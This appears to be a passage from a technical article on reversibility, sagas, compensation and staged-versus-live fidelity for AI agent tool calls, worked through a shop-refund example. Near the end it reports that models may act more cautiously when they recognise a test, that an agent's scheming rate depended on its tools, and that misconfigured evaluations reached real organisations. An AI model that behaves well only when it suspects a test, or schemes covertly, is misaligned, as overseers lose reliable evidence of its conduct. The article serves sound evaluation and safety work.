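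Card payment systems offer a hold that the harness could not create by itself. Suppose a customer orders an $80 lamp. The shop first requests an authorisation, in which the customer's bank approves the payment and sets aside $80 without transferring it. The shop can then capture the payment, which collects the money, or void the authorisation, which releases the hold. A harness can therefore authorise the payment while the agent is working, capture it on commit and void it on abort. An authorisation also lets the agent find out whether the bank accepts the card, which a queued request does not.

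The hold does affect the customer, who may see a pending charge and has $80 less to spend, sometimes for days after the shop voids the hold. Authorisations also expire, often after about a week, and the bank may refuse a new one. Refunds usually have no equivalent hold, so the $80 refund for order 5127 still has to wait in the outbox.

A query can disclose data even though it changes nothing in the shop's systems. Suppose the agent searches the web for a customer's name and address to check a delivery problem. The search company now has both, and a rollback in the shop's systems can't remove them from that company's records. Holding the query prevents the disclosure but leaves the agent without results. The harness can instead remove the personal details before sending the query, limit the agent to approved sites, or give it a local copy of the data to search.

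Physical actions can often be delayed too, and some can be tested in a simulator first. How far they can be repaired varies. If a warehouse robot puts a returned lamp on the wrong shelf, it can move the lamp back, but if it crushes the lamp for recycling, the shop can only buy another. Delay can also cause damage, for example if a command to close a leaking valve sits in a queue for an hour.

### Two requests that can't be undone

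Suppose the agent has to order a replacement lamp from a supplier that accepts no cancellations and book a courier that gives no refunds. The shop wants both or neither. Whichever request the harness makes first, the second may be refused, or the harness may crash before making it. The shop is then left with either a lamp it can't deliver or a courier with nothing to deliver.

Sending both requests at once doesn't help, because the companies still decide separately. Asking both beforehand whether they would accept helps only if their answers are binding. Otherwise, the courier could say yes and give its last van to another customer a second later.

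Databases solve this problem with two-phase commit. A coordinator asks every participant to prepare. A participant that agrees guarantees that it can still either commit or abort, even after a crash. If all agree, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells them to carry it out. Otherwise, it tells them to abort. The method depends on each participant's guarantee, and a harness can't provide that guarantee for a service that doesn't offer it.

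When a task involves two requests, it may be enough that one of them can be held and then confirmed or released. If the courier will hold a van for an hour without charge, the harness can reserve the van, order the lamp, and then confirm or release the van depending on the supplier's reply. A card authorisation can be used in the same way. This works only if the hold lasts until the supplier replies and the harness still confirms it after a crash.

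If neither company offers a hold or a cancellation, one transaction may go through without the other, and the harness can only choose which to attempt first. Ordering the lamp first is probably better, because the shop can look for another courier if the booking fails.

### Five classes of reversibility

Before an agent uses a tool, the agent's harness needs information on what kind of effect the tool has. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, preprint, November 2026) proposes five classes of effect and a draft registry of 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers.

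| Class | What recovery requires | Example from the registry | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | Reading rows from a database | 333 | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Saving a version of code in Git | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable state | Creating a database table | 18 | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
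| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No adequate recovery exists | Changing rows with a tool that commits immediately | 115 | Never act without authorisation |

An effect belongs in R1 only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent's account has permission to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A tool that the registry doesn't list counts as R4 unless a trusted description of it supports a lower class.

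A harness can easily stage a database update in a transaction, but the SQLite tool in the table's last example commits each update before it replies, so a later rollback command has nothing to undo. The class of an effect therefore depends on the tool and how the operator has set it up, as well as on the data. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a second update could restore the old values if the harness had saved them first.

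About a fifth of the tools are labeled R4, and they make up 57% of the tools that change anything. These are draft labels that Waghmare prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were more cautious and 6 were less cautious. The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1 in the registry, but Sufi rated only two tools R1. The two researchers don't present the review as an independent measure of accuracy. The review suggests that people will disagree about exact restoration, because the answer depends on who can see the change and who can reverse it.

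In further tests, how much could be recovered depended on the circumstances. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. Undoing a Git commit the usual way restored the files but not the record of an unfinished merge, so the R1 label in the table needs an exception.

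Waghmare and Sufi also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find out when a harness would have stopped to ask a person. Once the agent has read data, their session guard raises to R4 any request that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs, they could connect a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have paused that action in all 29 runs, while a rule that asks before every write would have paused it in 18. The guard would have paused the other 11 only because it treats a web page request as a possible leak.

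Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simpler rule. Either rule would interrupt people often. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the guard without an approval request. The recordings can't show whether people would have answered those requests correctly.

The classes leave a gap in how they treat notifications. An action meant to send information to an outsider is R4, even if the sender can delete the message. But if a notification is only a by-product, the class depends on whether the main change can be restored, so an order update that automatically emails the customer could count as restorable. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. For staging, it is safer to treat the email as a separate effect and hold it.

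### Sagas

When an effect can be compensated, a system can let it happen early and reverse it later if necessary. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, developed this idea for database transactions that run long enough to delay shorter ones. They divide the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and other programs' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that was done.

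Suppose the shop sells the $80 lamp in three steps, each with a compensating step:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the lamp | Release the reservation |
| 2 | Charge the customer $80 | Refund $80 |
| 3 | Book the courier | Cancel the courier |

If the courier can't take the booking, the shop refunds the $80 and then releases the lamp. In general, if Tᵢ is a step, Cᵢ is its compensation, and the step after Tⱼ fails, the system runs:

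T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may rely on earlier ones. For example, an agent might create a customer account and then attach a payment plan to it. If the harness deleted the account first, it might lose the reference it needs to cancel the plan.

A saga commits each step as soon as it finishes, so it avoids the long locks of a single transaction. However, as with Atomix's reversible effects, anyone can see and act on the intermediate results.

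If one step is irreversible, the shop should run it last, after every other step has succeeded. A saga with two irreversible steps has no safe order, because once one of them has happened, the shop can only keep trying to complete the other.

### What a refund leaves behind

Suppose the courier's refusal comes after the shop has charged the customer, emailed a receipt and paid its payment provider a $2.50 fee. The refund reverses only part of this:

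| What the charge affected | After the refund |
|---|---|
| The customer's money | The $80 returns, often several days later |
| The card statement | It lists a charge and a refund |
| The shop's $2.50 fee | The shop has lost it if the provider keeps fees on refunded charges |
| The customer's overdraft, if the charge caused one | The bank's overdraft fee remains unless somebody repays it |
| The receipt | The customer still has it, and perhaps a second email correcting it |

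The sale has been cancelled and the customer has the $80 back, which may be acceptable, but not everything is as it was before the charge. If the shop had authorised the payment and captured it only after booking the courier, it could have voided the hold and avoided most of these effects.

Compensation can also destroy work that someone did after the original step. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its earlier state but also erased the user's row. Restoring a saved copy of a text file erased the later edits in all eight tests in which someone had edited the file after the agent. A three-way merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four tests where they were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged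 for a person to resolve. A compensating step should therefore first check whether anyone has built on the change, much as a commit should check that the data is still current.

### Letting a model write the undo step

Traditional sagas require a programmer to write every compensation in advance. But an agent chooses its steps as it works, so several systems have used a language model to supply the compensations.

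Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEx* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will carry it out. Their system, also called GoEx, therefore runs the action, shows the person the result and offers to undo it. For a request to an online service, GoEx looks up the request that would undo it in a table called the reversion set. If the table has no entry, GoEx asks a model to write one, and then records whether it worked. This is meant to limit the model to one mistake for each kind of request, which is reasonable for a calendar entry but not for a large payment. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the requests it covers.

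Undoing an action requires the right details as well as the right reverse action. Patil and colleagues point out that undoing a Slack message with the wrong details could delete the wrong number of messages. Even a correct deletion can't make people forget a message they have read, so GoEx's undo does not always fully reverse an action.

GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change. It can keep the transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change, which guarantees that the change can be undone but may make other users wait. Or it can commit the change immediately and rely on a reverse command written by the model. GoEx tests that command on a small imitation database, which the model also writes. The test may miss a problem that only the real data would cause, such as two customers with the same name.

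When an action cannot be undone, GoEx limits the damage by restricting what the agent can access. If the user's request mentions Slack, for example, the agent receives only the Slack credentials. GoEx selects credentials with a simple text match, so a request that mentions the bank in passing could give the agent access to the bank too. Patil and colleagues present the system as a design with open research questions and report no success rate for the undo steps that models write.

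*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga structure to tasks that several agents share. A model generates a compensating operation for each operation, and a separate validation agent checks it. SagaLLM also records each operation's inputs and outputs, the reasons for it, and which later operations depend on it. If a flight booking fails, SagaLLM can use these dependencies to cancel the hotel booking but keep an unrelated restaurant reservation.

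Chang and Geng describe the rollback as returning the system to its original state. Their method can do this for data the system fully controls, but a model that validates a cancellation can't make the hotel waive its fee.

### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, presented in May 2026, leave the agent to choose its steps but give the recovery to an ordinary program. The program works from a log of everything the agent's tools have done:

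1. RAC records each tool call in a permanent log before the call runs, and adds the result afterwards.

2. If a call fails for what looks like a temporary reason, RAC waits and tries again. If that doesn't work, it asks a model to find another tool that could do the job.

3. If no alternative works, RAC uses the log to compensate for all the agent's completed actions, starting with the latest.

4. RAC adds an account of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

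RAC needs information on which tool reverses which, and where to find details such as a booking number. A developer can supply this, or a tool's description can name its compensating tool. Otherwise, RAC queries a model, so only the order of the work is fully independent of the model. In most of the tests, a model chose the compensations.

RAC treats a tool without a compensation as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that stopping at every such tool would interfere with harmless operations, such as printing a line of text. But RAC also treats a tool that sends emails this way, because no tool can unsend an email. A rollback could then appear complete even though the customer still has a confirmation for a cancelled trip. The reversibility classes instead default to irreversible for an unknown tool. This causes more interruptions, but it is the better default for an agent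 that can contact people or spend money.

Compensations can fail too. In RAC's published pseudocode, a failed compensation ends the rollback and returns an error for a person to handle. Earlier actions that the rollback hasn't reached stay in place.

The main comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer service tasks from τ²-bench. RAC succeeded on 97% of airline, 100% of retail and 99% of telecom tasks. SagaLLM's success rates were nearly the same (97%, 98% and 100%), but the benchmark also counts a run as successful if the agent declines the task and leaves no side effects. SagaLLM completed only 2% of the telecom tasks, while RAC completed 99%. Declining a task leaves nothing to repair, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of how well a system compensates.

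Perera and colleagues added three harder tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In one, machines break down temporarily, so the agent only has to retry. In another, they break down for good. In the third, the agent books flights for three people and the last booking always fails, so it must cancel the other two. The table gives the number of successes in three attempts:

| Task and model | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
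|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Temporary breakdown, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdown, GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Flight bookings, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Flight bookings, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results favour RAC overall, but they are weakest on the flight bookings, which depend most on compensation. Every system failed all three attempts with the stronger model. Perera and colleagues attribute the declines with that model to hallucination, though three attempts are too few to establish a cause.

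They also report that RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than SagaLLM in speed and token use (the amount of text the model processes) on complex problems. On the temporary breakdown, RAC used about 9,000 tokens and SagaLLM 71,000. On the flight bookings, RAC was more than twice as fast but used about twice as many tokens. SagaLLM's published code failed when the researchers ran it, so they tested a modified version, whose results may not fairly represent the original system.

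When the researchers removed the modified SagaLLM's limits on the permanent breakdown task, it made ten new plans, used five million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a simulation, this only wastes computing time, but real hotels and airlines could charge a fee for each cancelled booking, so a harness should limit compensations as well as retries.

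### Recovering when the outcome is unknown

Compensation works only if the system knows which effects took place. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when it doesn't. In the main experiment, a service carries out a request but the confirmation never reaches the agent. Each task runs twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with this fault, so that the benchmark measures recovery only on tasks the agent can otherwise do.

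The benchmark has 36 tasks in areas such as payments, databases and messaging, and the main results come from 12 set aside for testing. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded. Simple retries produced a duplicate effect in 53.3% of all trials that used them. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, recovering in 21.5% of cases with simple retries.

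Adding an idempotency key to every request raised the newer models' recovery rate only to 33.2%, because most of the services ignored the keys. When the researchers added key support to all 12 tasks, the rate rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. The remaining failures came from invalid or empty model replies.

Irreversible tasks weren't necessarily the hardest to recover. The test set had two, both involving messages. With simple retries, the Llama models recovered every time on the task whose service recognised repeated requests and never on the other. Two tasks are too few for a general comparison, but they show why the harness should plan recovery based on both the tool's reversibility class and whether the service recognises repeated requests.

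The timing of the fault made a large difference as well. Sah and colleagues compared three points of failure on four tasks where a change could stop halfway, again using the two commercial models:

| Method | Recovered, fault before the change | Recovered, fault during the change | Recovered, fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Try again with a key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
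| Check the service, then try again if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If a call is interrupted before it changes anything, the agent can safely try again. If the change was already complete, the agent can often find it by checking. In the only task where checking helped, the agent found that a new version of an online service was already in place, so it skipped that step and directed users to the new version. A half-finished change is harder to repair, and an idempotency key neither completes nor removes it. In a Git task, an interrupted command had left a lock file, and the recovery method had no permitted way to remove it.

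A system that can't check whether the service completed a request may choose not to resend it. In the tests with lost confirmations, this counted as recovery because the original request had succeeded. If the request had been lost instead, not resending it would have left an urgent alert unsent.

Sah and colleagues left sagas out of the comparison because the services had no registered compensations, and they didn't test faults during a compensation. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well compensation works. But it does show a danger for systems such as RAC, where a lost confirmation looks like a temporary failure and retrying may charge the customer twice. If the retry also fails, a rollback that reverses only the actions logged as completed may leave in place a charge logged as failed.

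Suppose the shop cancels the lamp sale while the outcome of the $80 charge is still unknown. If the harness requests a refund immediately, the provider may reject it because no charge exists yet, and the delayed charge may then go through. With a provider that supports idempotency keys, the harness should first send the charge again with its original key, even though the shop no longer wants the money. If that request succeeds, exactly one charge exists, and the harness can refund it using a separate key. If the provider doesn't support keys, someone has to find out what happened to the charge before the harness tries to reverse it.

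## How closely does a staged run match a live one?

A reviewer who approves a staged refund relies on the live refund turning out the same way. The fidelity gap is any difference between what happens in a staged run and what would happen in a live one. There is hardly any gap when the harness commits an open transaction, because the database keeps the rows the reviewer inspected. The gap appears where the staged run used a substitute, such as a test account, an emulated payment provider or a stand-in reply.

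Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a definition from research on robots:

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, and ψₛ and ψᵣ are the agent's scores on the same measure in the simulated and real settings. An agent that completes 90% of refunds in staging and 75% live has a gap of 15 percentage points.

A gap of zero between the staged and live scores does not prove that the runs match, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the emulated payment provider wrongly refuses five refunds in a hundred and wrongly accepts another five. The two scores are equal, but ten refunds turned out differently. A shop that approves refunds one at a time therefore also needs to compare the staged and live results action by action.

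### Six sources of the gap

| Source | How the refund could differ | What a full copy of the shop's system removes | What only a live run reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool behaviour | The emulated provider accepts a refund that the real one refuses | Differences in the shop's own software, if the versions match | How outside services behave |
| Data | The test orders are tidy, but order 5127 was paid partly by gift card | Missing or tidied records | Changes since the copy was made |
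| Permissions | The test account can refund any amount, but the live one has a $50 limit | Differences in the shop's own rules, if the copy includes its accounts | Limits that outside services set |
| Timing and failures | The provider replies immediately in staging but times out live | Very little, because the copy lacks the live system's other users | Actual delays and outages |
| Other people's responses | The customer disputes the amount | Nothing | The response itself |
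| The agent's own behaviour | The agent chooses a different action the second time | Differences caused by the data and tools it was given | What it does in live use |

The data in a staged run includes customer requests, so a shop that tests its agent only with neat English messages may overestimate how well it performs. Liu, Chen and colleagues report an earlier study of tool calls in which GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of cases when the user wrote in English and 28.5% when the user wrote in Chinese. For the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, the error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in values in Chinese where the tool accepted only English.

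A harness can add delays, errors and incomplete replies to the staged run, as Mohammadi and colleagues did when they tested Atomix. This shows whether the agent can recover from such faults, but the tester chooses how often they happen, so the shop has to get the real rate from its live logs.

A second model can play the customer, as in some benchmarks. This may reveal that the agent asks confusing questions, but the model's answers are also only imitations of a real customer's.

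### Imitating an outside service

The shop can copy its own database, but it has to imitate the payment provider. ToolEmu, a system from 2023, used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools, so nobody had to program them. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation took about 15 minutes this way, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be real-world risks.

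Newer models still emulate tools poorly. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 400 tool calls and asked them to predict both the reply and the resulting data. The models also received the tool's code and the data as it stood before the call, which is more than an emulator of an outside service usually has.

When a call changed no data, every model predicted this correctly at least 97% of the time. When a call changed between three and six values, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave exactly the right reply 76.5% of the time but the right resulting data only 8.5% of the time. The other models' accuracy also fell sharply on calls that changed data. Some errors may have been unavoidable because a result could depend on the computer's clock. The main test also ran the models without their extended reasoning. Even so, an agent using such an emulator would usually get a convincing reply,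 while the reviewer would get a wrong list of changes.

A simulator can return recorded replies instead of making them up. The one in *Firefly* (2026) answers from a store of real replies, and a model helps when a call doesn't exactly match a stored one. Of the replies that reached the agent, 78.9% were identical to a recorded one. Recorded replies suit lookups whose answers don't depend on what the agent has done. But if the agent refunds order 5127 and then looks it up, a recording made before the refund will still show it as "paid".

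In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real services to build imitations that keep track of changes. They sent valid and deliberately broken requests to the services from test accounts, and a model then wrote a program that reproduced the services' behaviour. They validated the method on 50 recorded traces covering 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app for messages and calendars. For each trace, they rebuilt the data that the real service had started from. They also tested an imitation based only on Lark's documentation.

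| Result from the real service | Traces | Imitation built from recordings agreed | Imitation built from documentation agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 25 | 23 | 12 |
| Failure | 25 | 24 | 17 |
| Total | 50 | 47 (94%) | 29 (58%) |

The imitation built from documentation reported success in eight cases where the real service had failed. That is the more dangerous error for staging, because the reviewer approves an action that then fails live, perhaps after other parts of the transaction have completed.

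The 94% agreement rate comes from only 50 traces, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 84%. It measures agreement on success or failure, not on the resulting changes. Because the researchers rebuilt the starting data each time, it also excludes errors caused by missing or outdated records. If each call had an independent 94% chance of agreeing, all the calls in a ten-call task would agree only about 54% of the time.

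### What recordings found in five imitations

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, imitated Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, and kept a record of the mistakes they found. They checked all five the same way:

1. They captured 169 pairs of requests and replies from real accounts.

2. They compared the imitation's replies with the real ones, looking at which fields were present, what type of value each field held, how an empty list appeared, and what side effects a change had.

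3. They wrote 328 automated tests to catch the same differences if they returned.

4. They tracked which of each service's functions had an imitation, a recording and a test.

This uncovered 11 recurring classes of bug, all of which the researchers fixed before they tested any agents. They also documented 65 quirks of the real services. Four of the bug classes show how an imitation could mislead a staged run:

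| Real service | Faulty imitation | Possible result in staging |
|---|---|---|
| Returns only a few fields after a change | Returned the whole record | The agent appears able to confirm a change without a second call |
| Leaves out a field that has no value | Included the field, marked as empty | A script that checks whether the field exists takes the wrong path |
| Calculates a value when asked | Returned a fixed value | The agent acts on an old figure |
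| Makes particular further changes | Made different further changes | The reviewer sees the wrong list of effects |

The first was the most common. All four can occur without an error message, so a developer who only checked that the imitation ran would probably miss them.

The imitations cover 189 of the five services' 248 functions, including only 45 of Slack's 83. An agent that relies on a missing function would fail in staging but might succeed live. The researchers also knowingly left two differences from the live services, one in fields that Calendar sometimes omits. The 11 classes include only faults that the recordings exposed, so they don't indicate how many remain.

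Recordings also go out of date. Li, Choe and colleagues captured or refreshed theirs in March 2026, within two weeks of testing the agents. A team that keeps an imitation for longer should compare it with the live service again regularly, and whenever the provider announces a change.

### Faults that raise no error

A sandbox can also give wrong answers to questions that its designers didn't expect. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested whether an agent at a simulated investment firm would email people who hadn't agreed to receive marketing. The agent searched 415 invented contact records through simulated tools. During the pilot, Voroshilov found four faults:

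| What the agent did | What the sandbox returned | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Used search syntax that the sandbox didn't recognise | An empty list | The agent was misled into thinking that nobody matched |
| Misspelled a field name in a filter | The whole database | The agent believed it had filtered the records |
| Looked up a client's portfolio | The same plausible figures for every client | The agent couldn't notice its own mistakes |
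| Searched more broadly than it should have | The 50 most compliant records | The agent couldn't reach the people it was supposed to leave alone |

In each case, the agent received what looked like a normal reply. The last fault made the agent look safer than it was, because the sandbox hid the people it might have wrongly contacted. No failing test revealed this. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent.

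The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45. A script now makes fifteen checks before every run. Voroshilov also corrected an error in the analysis, which had counted emails as sent when a safeguard had blocked them. That error had reversed the result of a comparison between safeguards.

The shop could have the same problem with refunds if the agent searches for orders marked "defective" but misspells the name of the status field. PostgreSQL would reject the query, and the agent could correct it. An imitation database that ignores unknown fields would return every order, and the agent might stage thousands of refunds. The reviewer would reject them and blame the agent for a mistake that the real database would have stopped. Before using a sandbox, the shop should test it with misspelled fields, missing records and impossible amounts, and check that it returns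 the same errors as the live system.

A sandbox can also be less isolated than its operator believes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations, which were assumed to be staged, had reached real organisations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A harness can test for this before each run by trying to contact a server that the operator owns outside the sandbox. If the server receives the request, the harness shouldn't start the agent.

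### Do more realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour?

Li, Fung and colleagues argue that simplified environments make agents look safer than they are. They compare ToolEmu with OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark that gives agents a real command line, browser and messaging tools inside containers. Agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the relevant OpenAgentSafety tasks, while the failure rate in ToolEmu was 23.9%.

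The two figures aren't directly comparable. The OpenAgentSafety range counts only tasks classed as vulnerable to unsafe behaviour, while 23.9% is the result for the safest agent in ToolEmu. The benchmarks also use different tasks and definitions of failure. In their own experiment, Li, Fung and colleagues evaluated twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found that the four rankings agreed no better than random ones would. Because benchmarks vary so much, a higher unsafe rate can't be attributed specifically to realism.

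The argument is still plausible, because an agent can't delete the wrong records if the sandbox doesn't contain them. In Voroshilov's last fault, a simplified environment hid unsafe behaviour. Small differences in the available tools can also matter a lot. Li, Fung and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues in which removing one tool cut an agent's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) from 59% to 3%.

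A fair test of realism would give the same agents the same tasks in a simple environment and a realistic one, and score both the same way. There is little evidence of this kind yet, because only 5 of the 40 benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues examined run in containers or on live systems.

### The agent's own behaviour

Even in a perfect copy, an agent may not do the same thing twice. *The Replay Gap* (2026) rebuilt the state of partly finished tasks by repeating the recorded actions in fresh containers, then had an agent continue from there. Only one of the 11,702 repeated actions gave a different return code from the original, although matching codes don't prove that all the files were identical.

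The agents' later actions still differed from the original runs. The study measured the difference on a scale from 0, for the same sequence of actions, to 1, for a completely different one. In control runs that kept the same model, the average difference ranged from 0.09 to 0.72, depending on the model and the point where the new run began. In runs that switched to another model, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.95. A team that runs its agent once in staging and once live therefore can't tell whether a difference came from the environment or from the agent.

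A model may also behave differently because it takes the setting for a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research from 2025 and 2026 on this question. Recognising a test can change behaviour that matters for safety, but the size and even the direction of the change vary between models. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but a model may also do so without mentioning a test, because of what it learned about evaluations during training. Searching the trace for remarks about testing therefore cannot reliably rule out the effect.

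Some models that recognise a test might carry on as usual, while others become more cautious. Invented data can reveal that a run is staged. In Voroshilov's sandbox, for example, every email address ended in ".invalid", which no working address uses. Realistic data would make the test harder to recognise, but it wouldn't show how a model would react if it recognised the test anyway.

This matters less if the harness commits the staged changes themselves, since the reviewer has already inspected whatever the agent did, including anything it did because it suspected a test. The danger is greater if the shop stages 500 practice refunds, finds no mistakes, and then lets the agent issue refunds without a check. The agent may have been careful only because it thought it was being tested.

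Staging every refund, including the real ones, reduces this danger because the agent has no separate practice setting to recognise. The agent may still infer from a "queued" reply that somebody will review its work. But it gets the same reply whether or not the refund later goes through, so it can't use the reply to tell which refunds will have real effects.

### Running matched actions

Agents vary so much from run to run that the first measurement should leave the model out. The harness sends the same calls to the staged and live settings and compares the results. *AgentOrch* (2026) validated a simulator of workplace tools this way. It recorded tool calls on the real services where possible and replayed them one at a time in the simulator. After the researchers adjusted for differences in details such as IDs and times, the two settings agreed on tool execution in 97.20% of cases and scored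 99.32% on side effects.

Those scores come from reference solutions, which follow a correct route through each task. An agent that makes mistakes will send more unusual requests, and the simulator may handle those less accurately. A shop comparing staged and live runs should therefore include calls from its agent's failed runs.

For the shop, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Choose calls from past traces, starting with those that are safe to run live. Looking up the shop's own orders is a good start. Next come changes that the shop can fully restore, made to an order that a staff member placed for the purpose. After that, the shop could refund $1 to its own card.

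2. Give both settings the same starting data and equivalent permissions, and note which version of each service is running.

3. Send the calls in the same order, without a model.

4. Compare the replies and the resulting changes separately. Decide beforehand which fields to ignore, such as random IDs.

5. Repeat the calls within each setting, from the same starting data, to find out how much the results vary anyway.

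Comparing replies and changes separately can produce four results:

| | Same changes | Different changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same reply | The two settings match on this call | The gap is hidden from the agent |
| Different reply | The gap may be harmless, unless the agent reacts to the reply | The gap is visible in both |

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld. With ordinary settings, only 42 replays matched the original in their replies, database changes and final verdict. When Liu and Lu ignored the replies, 66 matched. Most of the rejected replays differed only in text about when a login token (a temporary pass to the service) would expire. In four runs, however, the replies and the verdict matched but the database contents didn't. The study compared recordings with simulated replays, not with a live service, but the same problems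 apply to that comparison.

In one experiment, Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to two replays of the same run. Both replays returned the same success message, but they stored rows with different reset codes because their random-number generators were in different states. When the researchers set the generators to the same state, the difference disappeared. It may have been harmless, since either code could have been valid.

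Another hidden difference in the same run changed the result of a later call. The run had logged in repeatedly, and one replay had received 20 different login tokens while the other had received the same token every time. Both replays had passed every comparison up to that point. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to add a playlist with the first one. In the replay with 20 tokens, the first was still valid, so the service added the playlist. In the other, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the service refused. A shop should therefore compare whole sequences of calls as well as single ones.

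### How much a good result establishes

A small test can miss differences between staged and live runs. If 100 refunds match in both, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That would be 300 refunds a year for a shop that issues 10,000. The test calls also have to resemble the real work, because a test of 100 $1 refunds would miss extra checks that a provider applies only above $500.

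The shop can collect more evidence at no extra risk from refunds it issues anyway. Each time the harness commits one, it can save the staged prediction and compare it with the provider's actual reply and the resulting payment record. This measures how much staged and live results differ on real orders, amounts and permissions. But the comparison covers only refunds that passed the check, so it can't show whether the imitation wrongly refused others.

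The shop should measure the agent's behaviour only after this. It can run the agent many times on the same tasks in both settings, with a reviewer approving every live effect, and calculate G from the scores. If the staged and live tools behaved the same on nearly every matched call, but the agent's scores differ between settings by more than they vary within one, the cause is more likely to be the agent's behaviour, the data or other people's responses than the tools.

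The shop shouldn't combine all its evidence into one average. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about live use can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. Suppose the shop finds 99% agreement on tool behaviour but has tested only with an administrator's account. It can predict what the payment provider will do with a valid refund request, but it has no evidence that the agent's own account is allowed to send one. The shop would learn more about that permission from one live $1 refund sent by the agent's account than from another thousand staged refunds sent by the administrator.
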